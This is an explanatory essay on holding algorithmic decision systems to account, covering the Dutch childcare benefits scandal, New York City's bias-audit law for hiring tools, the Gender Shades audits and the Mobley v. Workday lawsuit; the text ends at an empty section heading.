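### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

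The Dutch Tax Administration pays working parents a childcare allowance in advance and later checks whether they were entitled to it. A risk model selected applications for officials to check by hand. In 2020, the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the model used whether an applicant had Dutch nationality as an input. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that applicants without Dutch nationality received higher risk scores, and that the officials checking applications could not see why one had scored highly.

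The Tax Administration also kept a separate list of suspected fraudsters, known by its Dutch initials FSV. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025) reports that the list included people's nationality, notes on a "non-western appearance" and donations to mosques, and that 26,000 people were wrongly accused of tax fraud. The list covered much more than childcare, and it was not the risk model, although accounts of the scandal often treat the two as one.

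A high score led only to a check, and most of the harm came afterwards, from the rules and the officials who applied them. Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves, and for years the Tax Administration held that anyone who could not prove they had paid their full share was entitled to nothing. A parent who had received €10,000 and could not account for €500 might have to return all €10,000. If officials decided a parent had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, they refused the parent an affordable repayment plan.

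Officials also recovered debts from families' other benefits. Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden* (2026) describes how the Tax Administration reclaimed childcare allowance from one mother for 2007 and for every year from 2011 to 2017. The agency took some of the money from her housing, health-care and child benefits, and each deduction left the family less able to meet the next claim. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) links the recoveries to serious financial trouble, divorces and the removal of children from their parents.

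Several bodies called the state to account:

| Year | Forum | Actor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | National Ombudsman | Tax Administration | A recommendation to compensate more than 200 families |
| 2019 | Council of State | Tax Administration | An end to the all-or-nothing rule |
| 2020 | Parliamentary inquiry | Ministers, officials, parliament and the courts | The government's resignation in January 2021 |
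| 2021 and 2022 | Data Protection Authority | Tax Administration | Fines of €2.75 million for its use of nationality and €3.7 million for FSV |
| 2026 | District court in The Hague | The state | Liability to one mother's children |

The early forums failed many parents. The ombudsman could not enforce the recommendation. The Council of State, the highest court for these cases, could have stopped the all-or-nothing rule but upheld it for years before changing course. Parents could appeal, but this rarely helped them because the judges read the law as harshly as the officials did.

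The consequences for those responsible were also limited. The government resigned two months before an election that was already due. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party won it, and he led the next government too. The fines were a public judgment that the Tax Administration had broken the law, but they moved money from one part of the state to another. A fine paid from public funds puts less pressure on an agency than the same fine would put on a company.

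A forum also depends on the actor for information. NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken* (2026) reports that the Ministry of Finance held sensitive documents in a "data vault" and had not shared them with a parliamentary committee of inquiry. The matter is under independent investigation. Sandra Palmen, now the state secretary in charge of compensation, was one of the officials who warned early on that the state was treating parents unjustly. Some people in the Tax Administration could therefore see the problem but lacked the power to stop it.

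### What a better model would have prevented

Training the model without nationality and testing it for disparities could have reduced the number of non-Dutch parents whom officials singled out for checks. That would have mattered, because suspecting people because of their nationality is wrong in itself, even if the check finds nothing. But it would have done little about the punishment that followed.

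Suppose officials could check 100 applications a month, 70 of them from non-Dutch parents, and found a mistake in 40% of each group's applications. Under the all-or-nothing rule, 40 families would lose their whole allowance, 28 of them non-Dutch. If retraining cut the number of non-Dutch applications checked to 35 and the share with mistakes stayed the same, 40 families would still lose their allowance, 14 of them non-Dutch and 26 Dutch.

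A more accurate model would have made matters worse. If it had found mistakes in 60 of every 100 applications it selected, 60 families would have lost their allowance. The developers would have seen an improvement because the model predicted the label better. A rule that made parents repay only what they could not justify would have left most of these families with small debts, whichever model selected them.

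Retraining the model also would not have helped parents who lost their allowances for other reasons. When officials suspected a childcare agency of fraud, they sometimes stopped the allowances of all the parents who used it.

Van Schie and colleagues argue that suspicion of migrant families predates the software. They draw on the historian Chelsea Schields, who traces the association between migrant families and welfare dependence to publicly funded research in the 1970s on Surinamese and Antillean families. This history makes it plausible that officials would have targeted the same people without a model, but it doesn't show how many of them would have been targeted.

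### What compensation has achieved

In 2020, the government decided to compensate the victims, and at first it expected several thousand. Recognised parents receive at least €30,000 and can claim more for further damage. According to NPO Radio 1, about 70,000 people had come forward by October 2026, and the government had recognised 44,000 of them. The budget was approaching €12 billion, or more than €270,000 per recognised parent. It also has to cover payments to children and administrative costs.

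Retraining could not have provided this money, but it has been slow to arrive. Parents can claim for further damage through a government desk or through a foundation, Stichting Gelijkwaardig Herstel. In parliamentary questions titled *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen*, Moinat (2026) cites a wait of 180 days before the foundation starts on a claim.

The foundation settles about 300 claims a month, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026), and Palmen says it must settle at least 675 a month to finish by the end of 2027, the government's target. If 675 a month would just meet that target, about 10,000 claims remain, which would take until the summer of 2029 at the present rate. Palmen told parliament that a year's delay would cost about €200 million, as Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer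 wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) reports. Some parents are already claiming penalty payments because their cases have taken too long.

Money also cannot repair some of the damage. The government had promised to re-examine the files of all the children the authorities took from affected families, but EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reports that this will not happen for now. One couple in the story had only recently got their daughters, aged 12 and 13, back from a foster family.

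The scheme has probably also paid many people who were not victims. According to NL Times, seven sources told the newspaper NRC that this was true of at least 20,000 of the 44,000 recognised parents. The government had treated parents as victims if the Tax Administration stopped their allowance without a letter giving them a chance to respond. Officials warned from the start that many of these parents had received letters. The sources said politicians ignored the warnings because they feared being accused of treating citizens unfairly again.

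If the sources are right, at least 45% of the people the scheme accepted as victims were not victims, and it has wrongly paid out €600 million or more. The ministry did not explicitly deny the findings but said it could not draw a sound conclusion without reassessing every file. The government had to choose between two errors, as developers do when they set a model's cut-off. A stricter test would have saved money but turned away more real victims, many of whom the state had already wrongly accused of lying.

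Courts can go further in individual cases. In November 2026, the district court in The Hague held the state liable to the children of the mother whose debts had grown over eight years. The state had argued that an existing payment scheme for children was enough. The court found that officials could have foreseen the family's financial collapse and had to consider the children's interests, as the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child requires. It stressed that the case was exceptional and did not make the state liable to every affected child. The court has yet to determine the damages in the case, which concerns recoveries that began with the allowance for 2007.

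### Do technical fixes displace political ones?

In *Beyond Debiasing*, a report for the campaign network European Digital Rights (EDRi), Balayn and Gürses (2021) argue that relying on technical fixes does political harm. A company that corrects its own model chooses the fairness measure, the groups to compare and the size of gap to tolerate. It therefore decides what counts as discrimination, which Balayn and Gürses think lawmakers should do. The hiring model that exactly reproduced the recruiters' marks satisfied equalized odds but failed demographic parity, so its vendor could determine whether it passed by choosing the measure.

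Research has examined companies that sell résumé-screening tools and describe them as unbiased. Some of these companies looked fair because they defined protected attributes crudely, for example by treating gender as only male or female, and left out others, such as disability and social class. A company can also choose its measure of fairness after running several tests. This problem affects audits as well as retraining, because a company can give auditors selective or even artificial data.

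Their other objection is that improving a model diverts attention from whether anyone should use it. A system that assigned bad working conditions equally to every group would be fair by most measures but still harm people. Zajko makes a similar point about policing, where researchers often try to improve police tools instead of asking whether those tools serve justice. In the Dutch case, a model that flagged every nationality at the same rate could still have sent families through the same recovery process. EDRi's *If AI is the problem, is debiasing the solution?* concludes that some systems "should simply not be used", regardless of their technical performance.

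Fairness methods also need data that an organisation can misuse. A developer usually has to know people's nationality to find out whether a model treats nationalities differently, but the Tax Administration used the same information to single people out. Balayn and Gürses want strict limits on access to sensitive data, for audits as well as for retraining. These limits would protect people from some forms of profiling but make other forms harder to detect. Keeping the data with a separate body that can test the model but takes no part in decisions about individuals could reduce this conflict.

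The claim that technical work displaces political action is harder to establish than the claim that it gives companies discretion. Balayn and Gürses base the first claim largely on EU policy documents, which covered biased data at length but structural discrimination only briefly. That emphasis does not show that policymakers would have adopted stronger measures if fairness methods had not existed. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires data to be examined for bias but also bans some uses outright. Amsterdam likewise tried reweighing, then stopped using its welfare model after a pilot.

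Other researchers think that algorithms and technical work can help a forum hold people accountable. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argue that discrimination by an algorithm can be easier to detect and prove than discrimination by a person. A recruiter may hide the reasons for a rejection or not know them. An investigator also can't have the recruiter forget an applicant and then judge the same person as a member of another group. With a model, the investigator can run that test thousands of times, and can also examine the training data and the label the model was trained to predict.

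The health-care algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness is good evidence for this argument. Mullainathan and other researchers traced its racial bias to the label and could calculate how much a different label would help. The Dutch risk model also supports the argument, since an explicit nationality input is easier to prove than an official's private suspicion. But Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein say their claim depends on rules that require organisations to keep records and open them to scrutiny. Without such rules, a company can invoke trade secrecy, and its model may be harder to examine than the decisions of a recruiter who has to testify.

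Rediet Abebe and colleagues defend a broader role for technical research in *Roles for Computing in Social Change* (2020). They argue that computing can measure a social problem, force people to state their goals precisely, show the limits of technical solutions and draw new attention to old injustices. Researchers have shown one such limit by proving that calibration and equal error rates generally conflict.

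Abebe and colleagues recognise that attention to technology can also distort people's understanding of a problem. For example, the risk model helped make the childcare scandal famous outside the Netherlands, but someone who knows only about the model might conclude that removing nationality from it would have solved the problem.

A developer can retrain a model before anyone suffers, which is one clear advantage over most forms of accountability. Van Schie and colleagues list eight Dutch government systems they consider discriminatory. Seven had been withdrawn or replaced by 2023, after three to 15 years in use (the median was seven). The list is partial and includes only systems whose problems came to light, so others may have run longer.

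Van Schie and colleagues think officials could find many such problems in advance by examining the categories a system uses and where they came from. Their main example is a welfare-fraud model in Rotterdam, which used 315 variables, including enrolment in language courses and several related to motherhood. This review requires no outcome data, so a city could do it before the first investigation. But they did their analysis after journalists had exposed the model's bias. Officials who read the same list in 2018, without knowing the outcome, may not have seen the danger or had the authority to act on it.

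## Do mandatory and public bias audits change outcomes?

Discriminatory systems often run for years before anyone outside the organisation measures their effects, and a bias audit can shorten that time. New York City has required employers to commission bias audits of their hiring tools since July 2023. Researchers also audit products independently and name the companies in their published results. The companies named in one audit of face-analysis software greatly reduced their error rates afterwards. There is no comparable evidence that New York's law has made hiring fairer.

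### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144, which covers "automated employment decision tools" that assess people for a job or promotion. An employer or employment agency may not use such a tool for a job based at an office in the city unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Most employers lease these tools from vendors. A vendor may arrange an audit for its customers, but the employer is legally responsible for making sure one is done.

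DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) narrows the definition so that the law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. An employer that gives a résumé score and an interview equal weight therefore doesn't need an audit, but one that uses the same software and counts the score for 60% of the decision must have one.

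For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{group's selection rate}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}$$

For a tool that reproduces the recruiters' marks on the 200 applicants, the ratios are 1.00 for group A and 0.50 for group B. The auditor has to calculate these ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for every combination of the two, but not for age or disability.

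Many tools score applicants instead of selecting them. For these tools, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants instead of the selection rate. This can be a poor guide to who gets an interview. Suppose 55 of 100 people in group A and 45 of 100 in group B score above the median, which gives group B a ratio of 0.82. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 16 of them come from group A, the ratio among those interviewed is 0.25.

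The employer must post a summary on its website with the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants, and each group's rate and impact ratio. It must also tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so a low one is not itself a violation. DCWP's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), confirms that employers don't have to take any specific action because of an audit's results. An employer with a ratio of 0.50 complies with the law by publishing it, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

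### Who published an audit

About five months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for audits as a job seeker might (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The students checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants.

Those low numbers don't show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used a hiring tool, or may have decided that theirs carried too little weight in the decision to count. Others may have emailed their notices instead of posting them online. But some may not have known about the law, or may have commissioned an audit without publishing the results. In every case, an outsider finds nothing on the employer's website. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance," in which researchers can count the employers that comply but not the ones that violate the law.

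Employers also have a reason not to publish their results. Publishing a ratio of 0.50 could help someone bring a discrimination lawsuit, which can cost much more than the maximum penalty for one continuing violation, about $547,500 a year.

The published results are therefore probably better than the unpublished ones. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) report that 96% of the 386 impact ratios in Wright's collection were above 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. They then gathered every audit they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

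In this larger collection, 53% of audits included at least one ratio below 0.8. That is compatible with the 96% figure because an audit contains many ratios (the résumé-screening example in the city's rule has 23), and one can be low even when nearly all the others are high. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, rather than by sex alone.

The audit reports cannot show whether tools improved. Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 follow-up for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some of the new reports appeared to reuse data from the same period as the old ones, and others mixed old and new data. Without a version number for the tool, a reader can't tell whether a ratio changed because the vendor retrained the model, because different people applied, or because the auditor chose different records.

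### Enforcement

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of the law's first two years and called enforcement "ineffective". The Comptroller's auditors posed as members of the public and called the city's 311 hotline to complain about hiring tools. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of these calls never reached the department. The hotline told one caller to complain to the employer.

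The department received very few complaints, but this is weak evidence of compliance. Some calls were misrouted, and applicants who get no notice usually have no way of knowing that software was involved.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as the auditor's independence, the data and where the company had posted the results. Researchers already knew that these companies had published an audit, so the review did not cover employers that had published none, where the most serious violations would be.

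Wright and colleagues understood the law to depend on complaints, but the Comptroller found that the department could look for violations itself and rarely did. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, who write for a consulting firm that sells these audits, describes the city's reply. The department said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and pointed to its limited resources. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full, including better handling of complaints and closer reviews of published audits. But it declined to investigate why there were so few complaints, to set up ways of finding violations without complaints, or to pursue all 17 cases the Comptroller had identified. The promised improvements would do little about employers that publish no audit and whose applicants don't suspect a violation.

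Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner in 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to its clients, reports that the department has more money and staff, a new division for research and data analysis, and an interest in algorithmic decisions. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) describes Levine's strategy as enforcing the laws the city already has. The New York City Council has also passed *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026), which orders research into how hiring tools and other algorithms affect employees. These changes make it more likely that someone will check hiring audits properly, but the department also has to police junk fees, subscriptions and personalised prices.

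### Gender Shades and its follow-up

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial products that classified faces as male or female, sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++). Existing collections of photographs contained few darker-skinned women, so they built their own from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries. They then compared error rates by sex and skin type, and named the companies when they published the results.

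Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They added two companies that the first audit had not covered, Amazon and Kairos. These are the error rates for darker-skinned women:

| | First audit | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |
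| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |

The photographs included 271 of darker-skinned women. IBM's errors on these fell from about 94 to 46, and even that improvement is far too large to be chance. The named companies' overall error rates fell by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points, and their error rates for lighter-skinned men stayed below 1%, so the companies did not narrow the gap by making results worse for that group.

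The comparison with Amazon and Kairos suggests that the publicity caused the improvement. In August 2018, these two companies' error rates were still in the range where the companies named in the audit had started, which would be surprising if the whole industry had been improving at the same pace. But nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos earlier, so their own trend is unknown, and five companies are a small sample. IBM also said it had been working on a more accurate version for months before the audit came out, so the audit may have sped up some of this work instead of starting it.

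Microsoft reported that it had expanded and revised its training and test data, collected new data covering more skin tones, and improved the classifier. IBM said it had used broader training data. The accountability came from outside the companies, but the remedy was to change how the models were trained, mostly in the way Chen, Johansson and Sontag recommend when a model was trained on too few examples of a group. Neither company published enough detail to show how much each change contributed.

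The second audit also mattered because it found a much higher error rate than IBM had reported. IBM announced a rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women, using photographs it had gathered to resemble the original test, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 17%.

Companies that know how an audit works can also prepare for it. A product that does well on parliamentary portraits may still do badly on poorly lit photographs. Companies don't always accept an audit's findings, and Amazon disputed the follow-up's methods and conclusions. In June 2020, IBM left the general facial recognition business and Amazon suspended police use of its product. Both acted during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, so the audits' effect is hard to isolate.

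Several features of this case made improvement more likely than in hiring. Anyone could buy access to the products and run the same photographs through each one. The correct answers were known, at least by the audit's definitions, so nobody could attribute the gap to real differences between the groups. Fixing the gap also made the products more accurate overall, which customers wanted. In hiring, an outside researcher needs data on an employer's real applicants to measure selection rates, and a vendor may fear that narrowing the gap will reduce accuracy.

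### What the reported totals can hide

Many applicants do not state their race or sex. The city does not allow auditors to guess, so these people drop out of the calculation. In Gerchick and colleagues' collection, 83% of audits lacked this information for some applicants, and several lacked it for more applicants than they had it for. If *x* applicants have no recorded group, a group's true selection rate could lie anywhere in the range

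$$\frac{\text{selected}}{\text{applied} + x} \;\le\; \text{rate} \;\le\; \frac{\text{selected} + x}{\text{applied} + x}$$

Suppose a tool selects 60 of 100 people in group A and 50 of 100 in group B, so the ratio of B's selection rate to A's is 0.83. Another 50 applicants did not state their group. If all 50 belonged to group B, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.56 to 1.11, depending on how many of them were selected. Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the ratios they could check might be below 0.8 on this extreme assumption. The share was 28% when they assumed that the missing applicants were distributed like the others.

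Pooling data across employers can also hide a disparity. Employers that use the same tool may share an audit based on their combined data. If one employer selects 60 of 100 people from group A and 30 of 100 from group B, and the others together select 405 of 900 from each group, the combined ratio of group B's selection rate to group A's is 0.94. Every employer in the pool can post that figure, including the one whose own ratio is 0.50.

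When a group is small, a low ratio may be due to chance. In the rule's résumé-screening example, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, and their ratio is 0.789. Selecting one more would raise the ratio to 0.90.

Comparing every group with the one that has the highest rate makes this worse, since that group may be on top by chance. Another example in the rule divides 168 applicants into 14 groups, two of which have four people each. Even if every applicant had a 50% chance of scoring above the median, there would be roughly an 80% chance that at least one group reached 75%. Any group at exactly 50% would then have a ratio of 0.67 or lower. An auditor may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, but a group of four is 2.4% of 168. The department has set no standard for statistical significance.

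A fixed threshold also misses real gaps in large groups. If a tool selects 5,000 of 10,000 people in group A and 4,500 of 10,000 in group B, the ratio of selection rates is 0.90, which passes the threshold. Yet the gap is about seven standard errors, and the tool selects 500 fewer people from group B.

Ferrara proposes tests that adapt to the size of the group. For large groups, the test compares the gap with its standard error, and for small ones it uses Bayesian inference to estimate which gaps are plausible given the few records available. The auditor can also work out the smallest gap the data could reveal. With 100 applicants in each of two groups and selection rates near 50%, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to about 14 percentage points, or about 31 points with 20 applicants in each group. Ferrara calls the range in which the data are inconclusive a "no-power zone". It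 would be more honest to report that a group fell in this zone than to give it a ratio to three decimal places, but this would not help members of small groups who do face discrimination. Detecting that discrimination would require more data, perhaps collected over several years.

Even a precise total can hide unequal treatment. Suppose a tool takes points off for career breaks and adds points for customer-service experience, and both are more common among women. If the effects cancel out, the tool selects women and men at the same rate and the impact ratio is 1.00. But a woman who took a career break and never worked in customer service still loses points, with nothing to offset them.

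Ferrara's test for this splits each person's score into the contributions of the individual inputs. A second model then tries to predict the person's sex from those contributions. If it does better than chance, the tool is reaching its decisions about women and men in different ways. A tool can therefore fail even if women and men get equal total scores. The test is strict, however, because a relevant qualification that more men than women hold could also help the second model predict sex. A separate method of Ferrara's checks whether a ranking still depends on the group after accounting for job-related inputs. An auditor who sees only selection rates can't use either method.

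### Who chooses the auditor, and who acts on the result

Under Local Law 144, the employer or vendor chooses and pays the auditor. The rule bars auditors who helped build the tool, work for the company or have a financial stake in it. But the department does not approve auditors, and an auditor that reports unfavorable results may lose customers to one that doesn't. During the public consultation, one commenter warned that auditing was becoming an industry with its own economic interests and should be regulated like any other industry.

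The rules also largely leave auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, as Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. If there are too few real records, an auditor may use test data, for which the department has set no requirements. Gerchick and colleagues found audits in which a random number generator had produced the applicants' scores. Random scores will usually give similar results for every large group, whatever the real tool does. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when most applicants' race or sex was missing, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. That could reflect lenient auditing, employers' reluctance to publish failures, or both.

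Gerchick and colleagues want employers to submit every audit to the enforcing agency, which would publish them all and keep the old versions. This would make it harder for employers to quietly replace an embarrassing audit, as they can now do by posting a new one at the same web address. Connecticut's new law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires employers to notify applicants but not to commission bias audits, according to *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). However, courts may consider an employer's efforts to test for bias, which gives employers some reason to test.

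Even if the audits were collected in one place, someone would still have to act on them. The department checks whether an audit exists and meets the rules, and it refers complaints of discrimination to the city's Commission on Human Rights. Local Law 144 requires neither body to review the published ratios and ask an employer with a ratio of 0.50 to justify it. Instead, job seekers have to find the report, understand it and apply elsewhere, which is hard for someone who needs a job.

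## Can the makers and users of a system be sued for its disparities?

Even if no agency acts on a bias audit, a rejected applicant can sue for disparate impact, and a court can then make the employer justify the gap, stop using the model and pay lost wages. Under Title VII, a case has three steps:

1. The applicant identifies a hiring practice and shows that it causes a significant disparity between groups.
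2. The employer tries to justify the practice by showing that it is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by pointing to an alternative that would serve the employer's needs with a smaller disparity, and that the employer refuses to adopt.

Duke Power's applicants knew that the company wanted a diploma or a test score, but an applicant turned down by a model may not know that a model was used, let alone which inputs it had or how it scored anyone else.

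To show a disparity, the applicant needs selection rates by group, such as the 60 and 30 out of 100 in the earlier example, and usually only the employer or the vendor has them. The applicant may not have to identify which input caused the disparity. Title VII normally requires plaintiffs to identify a particular practice, but it lets them challenge a whole decision process if nobody can separate its parts. They still have to show that the model, rather than the recruiters who read its scores, caused the gap.

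A learned model also makes disparities harder for the employer to justify. Even if the model reproduces the recruiters' marks perfectly, that doesn't show that it predicts job performance. Comparing its scores with how well people later did the job would be better evidence, but the employer has performance records only for the people it hired.

Finding an alternative is the hardest step for an outsider. Suppose a model trained on job performance would select 50 people from group A and 40 from group B, and those 90 would do the job as well as the original 90. Such a model would give the applicant a strong case, but unless the developer had already searched for one, the applicant's expert would struggle to build it without the employer's data.

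Age claims follow a different rule. In *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005) and *Meacham v. Knolls Atomic Power Laboratory* (2008), the Supreme Court held that an employer can defend itself by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. It does not have to show that it chose the option least harmful to older people.

### A software vendor as the employers' agent

In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software employers use to collect and screen job applications. Mobley said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through it since 2017 and got none of them. He is Black and over 40, and has anxiety and depression. Suing the employers would have meant a separate dispute about each job, but to sue Workday he had to persuade a court that laws written for employers and employment agencies also cover a software company.

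Federal employment discrimination statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. In Mobley's suit against Workday, Judge Rita Lin held that a company can be such an agent if employers hand over to it a function they traditionally perform themselves, such as rejecting candidates (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, 2024). If an employer instead sorts applicants by birth date in a spreadsheet and discards everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not an agent, because its software takes no part in deciding whom to hire. Workday's tools, as Mobley described them, recommend some candidates and reject others. One of his rejections arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, which suggested that no person had read the application.

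Lin's best argument is that exempting vendors would leave a gap in liability. She asked Workday to imagine a vendor that knowingly sells a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, without telling the employers that use it. The employers would not have intended to discriminate, so if the law did not cover the vendor, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. Workday thought that closing such a gap was a job for Congress. Lin replied that Congress had already closed it by including agents in the definition.

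The judge rejected Mobley's argument that Workday was an employment agency, since it did not find candidates for employers. She also dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination, because knowing that a tool has unequal effects is not the same as intending them. Few developers set out to disadvantage a group, so disparate impact is the only realistic basis for a lawsuit over most learned models.

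Mobley had no data on other applicants. Judge Lin inferred a disparity from his own rejections, which she compared to one employer rejecting 100 qualified people like him. That was enough at a stage when a judge assumes the complaint's facts are true and decides only whether the claim is plausible, but it would be weak evidence at trial. Because all the applications came from one man, the effects of his race, age and disability can't be separated from those of anything else on his résumé. Long runs of rejection also happen by chance. If each application has an independent 3% chance of success, about 5% of people who send 100 of them will be rejected every time.

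### From one applicant to 15,000

In May 2025, Lin allowed Mobley to invite other people aged 40 and over to join his age claim. The court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people who have applied through Workday since September 2020 and meet these conditions:

- Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened their application.
- The result was not a recommendation to hire them.
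- The employer received that result, or the software rejected them automatically.

Workday objected that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications using its software in this period, so hundreds of millions of people might join. Lin did not consider an allegation of widespread discrimination a reason to withhold notice from them. She reasoned that whether the AI has a disparate impact on people over 40 is a single question with the same answer for everyone in the group. Members did not have to show that they were qualified for the jobs, because the alleged injury was having to compete on unequal terms. That injury is enough to seek an order stopping the practice, though anyone seeking damages may have to prove more. The preliminary certification allowed the plaintiffs to notify people, and Workday could ask the court to undo it once both sides had gathered evidence.

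On November 10, 2026, Workday asked a judge to block an AI hiring class action that more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its filings, which also oppose the plaintiffs' request to bring nationwide class actions over race, sex, age and disability. Workday says it is a vendor that made none of the disputed decisions, and that there is no evidence its AI ever assessed most of the 15,000. It also argues that the disputed features came from two different companies, which trained them on different data. Each customer chooses whether to switch the features on. The hearing is set for March 9, 2027.

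One of Workday's arguments is that the plaintiffs reported the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. Such results would be expected if the features were harmless, but they could also occur if the features were harmful. Suppose employers without the features interview 5% of both older and younger applicants, while employers with them interview 5% of younger applicants and 3% of older ones. An older person who sends 20 applications can expect 19 rejections without the features and 19.4 with them. The applicant would not notice the difference, although the ratio of older to younger applicants' interview rates has fallen from 1 to 0.6.

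Detecting such a gap requires interview rates by age. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data they obtained does not include it, and declined to give an opinion on causation. If so, that is a serious weakness in an age discrimination case.

Workday also says that each employer's staff decide whom to reject, so a court would have to examine job by job whether Workday acted as an agent. If the plaintiffs had to prove the disparity job by job too, they would probably fail even if it were real. Suppose 100 older and 100 younger people apply for one vacancy, and the employer interviews 6 of the older applicants and 10 of the younger ones. That gap is about one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. The same gap across 100 such vacancies is about ten standard errors. An expert would have to compare people who applied for the same job before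 combining the results, since older people might apply for more competitive jobs.

### What the courts have decided so far

No court has decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. The rulings so far concern who can sue, under which laws and with what evidence.

In March 2026, Judge Lin held that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law (HR Dive, 2026), although two federal appeals courts have held that only employees can. In July, she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. The age claims could therefore still fail on appeal even if the plaintiffs prove a disparity.

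On June 22, Lin refused to dismiss several further claims. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that she let people living outside California bring claims under the state's anti-discrimination law, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters. Under that law, Workday is responsible for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are liable. She also let one plaintiff argue that the tools use medical leave and patterns typical of treatment and recovery as proxies for disability. She dismissed an Asian American plaintiff's race claim and a theory that Workday was liable as a direct employer, because the plaintiffs had added both without permission.

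Workday denies the allegations and told HR Dive that its tools "are not trained to use — or even identify" characteristics such as race, age or disability. That would be a good answer to a claim of disparate treatment, but the tools could still use proxies for those characteristics. Mobley's résumé, for example, showed that he graduated in 1995 from Morehouse, a historically Black college for men.

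### Who has the evidence

Workday has tested its tools for bias, but the plaintiffs cannot see the results. In May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled that attorney-client privilege protects the data, because Workday's lawyers selected it and used the tests to give legal advice. Workday said in a statement that it tests its products "rigorously" to confirm they do not harm protected groups (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). A company can apparently make such statements and still keep the results secret, since Beeler held that Workday did not give up the privilege by mentioning the tests publicly.

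In *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, Maatman, Brown and Underwood advise companies to have lawyers direct their bias tests so that the results can be privileged. The privilege has some merit, because companies might test less if plaintiffs could use every bad result against them. But a secret test can help only the company's own developers, not an applicant who has to prove a disparity.

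The applicants' records are also hard to get. Workday hosts them, but Beeler found that the company does not legally control its customers' data and so does not have to hand the records over. Some employers that received demands for the same records told the plaintiffs to ask Workday. The plaintiffs did win the right to see reports on Workday's own workforce, which are relevant because Workday uses the same tools in its hiring.

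The plaintiffs' lawyers bear some of the blame for the missing evidence. In her January *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026), Lin noted that they had received a list of Workday's customers three months earlier but had not demanded records from any of them. She wrote that the evidence strongly suggested they had been "asleep at the wheel". A case about a learned model needs lawyers with the money and staff to pursue hundreds of employers, and Lin doubted whether these lawyers meant to invest what was needed.

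### The federal retreat

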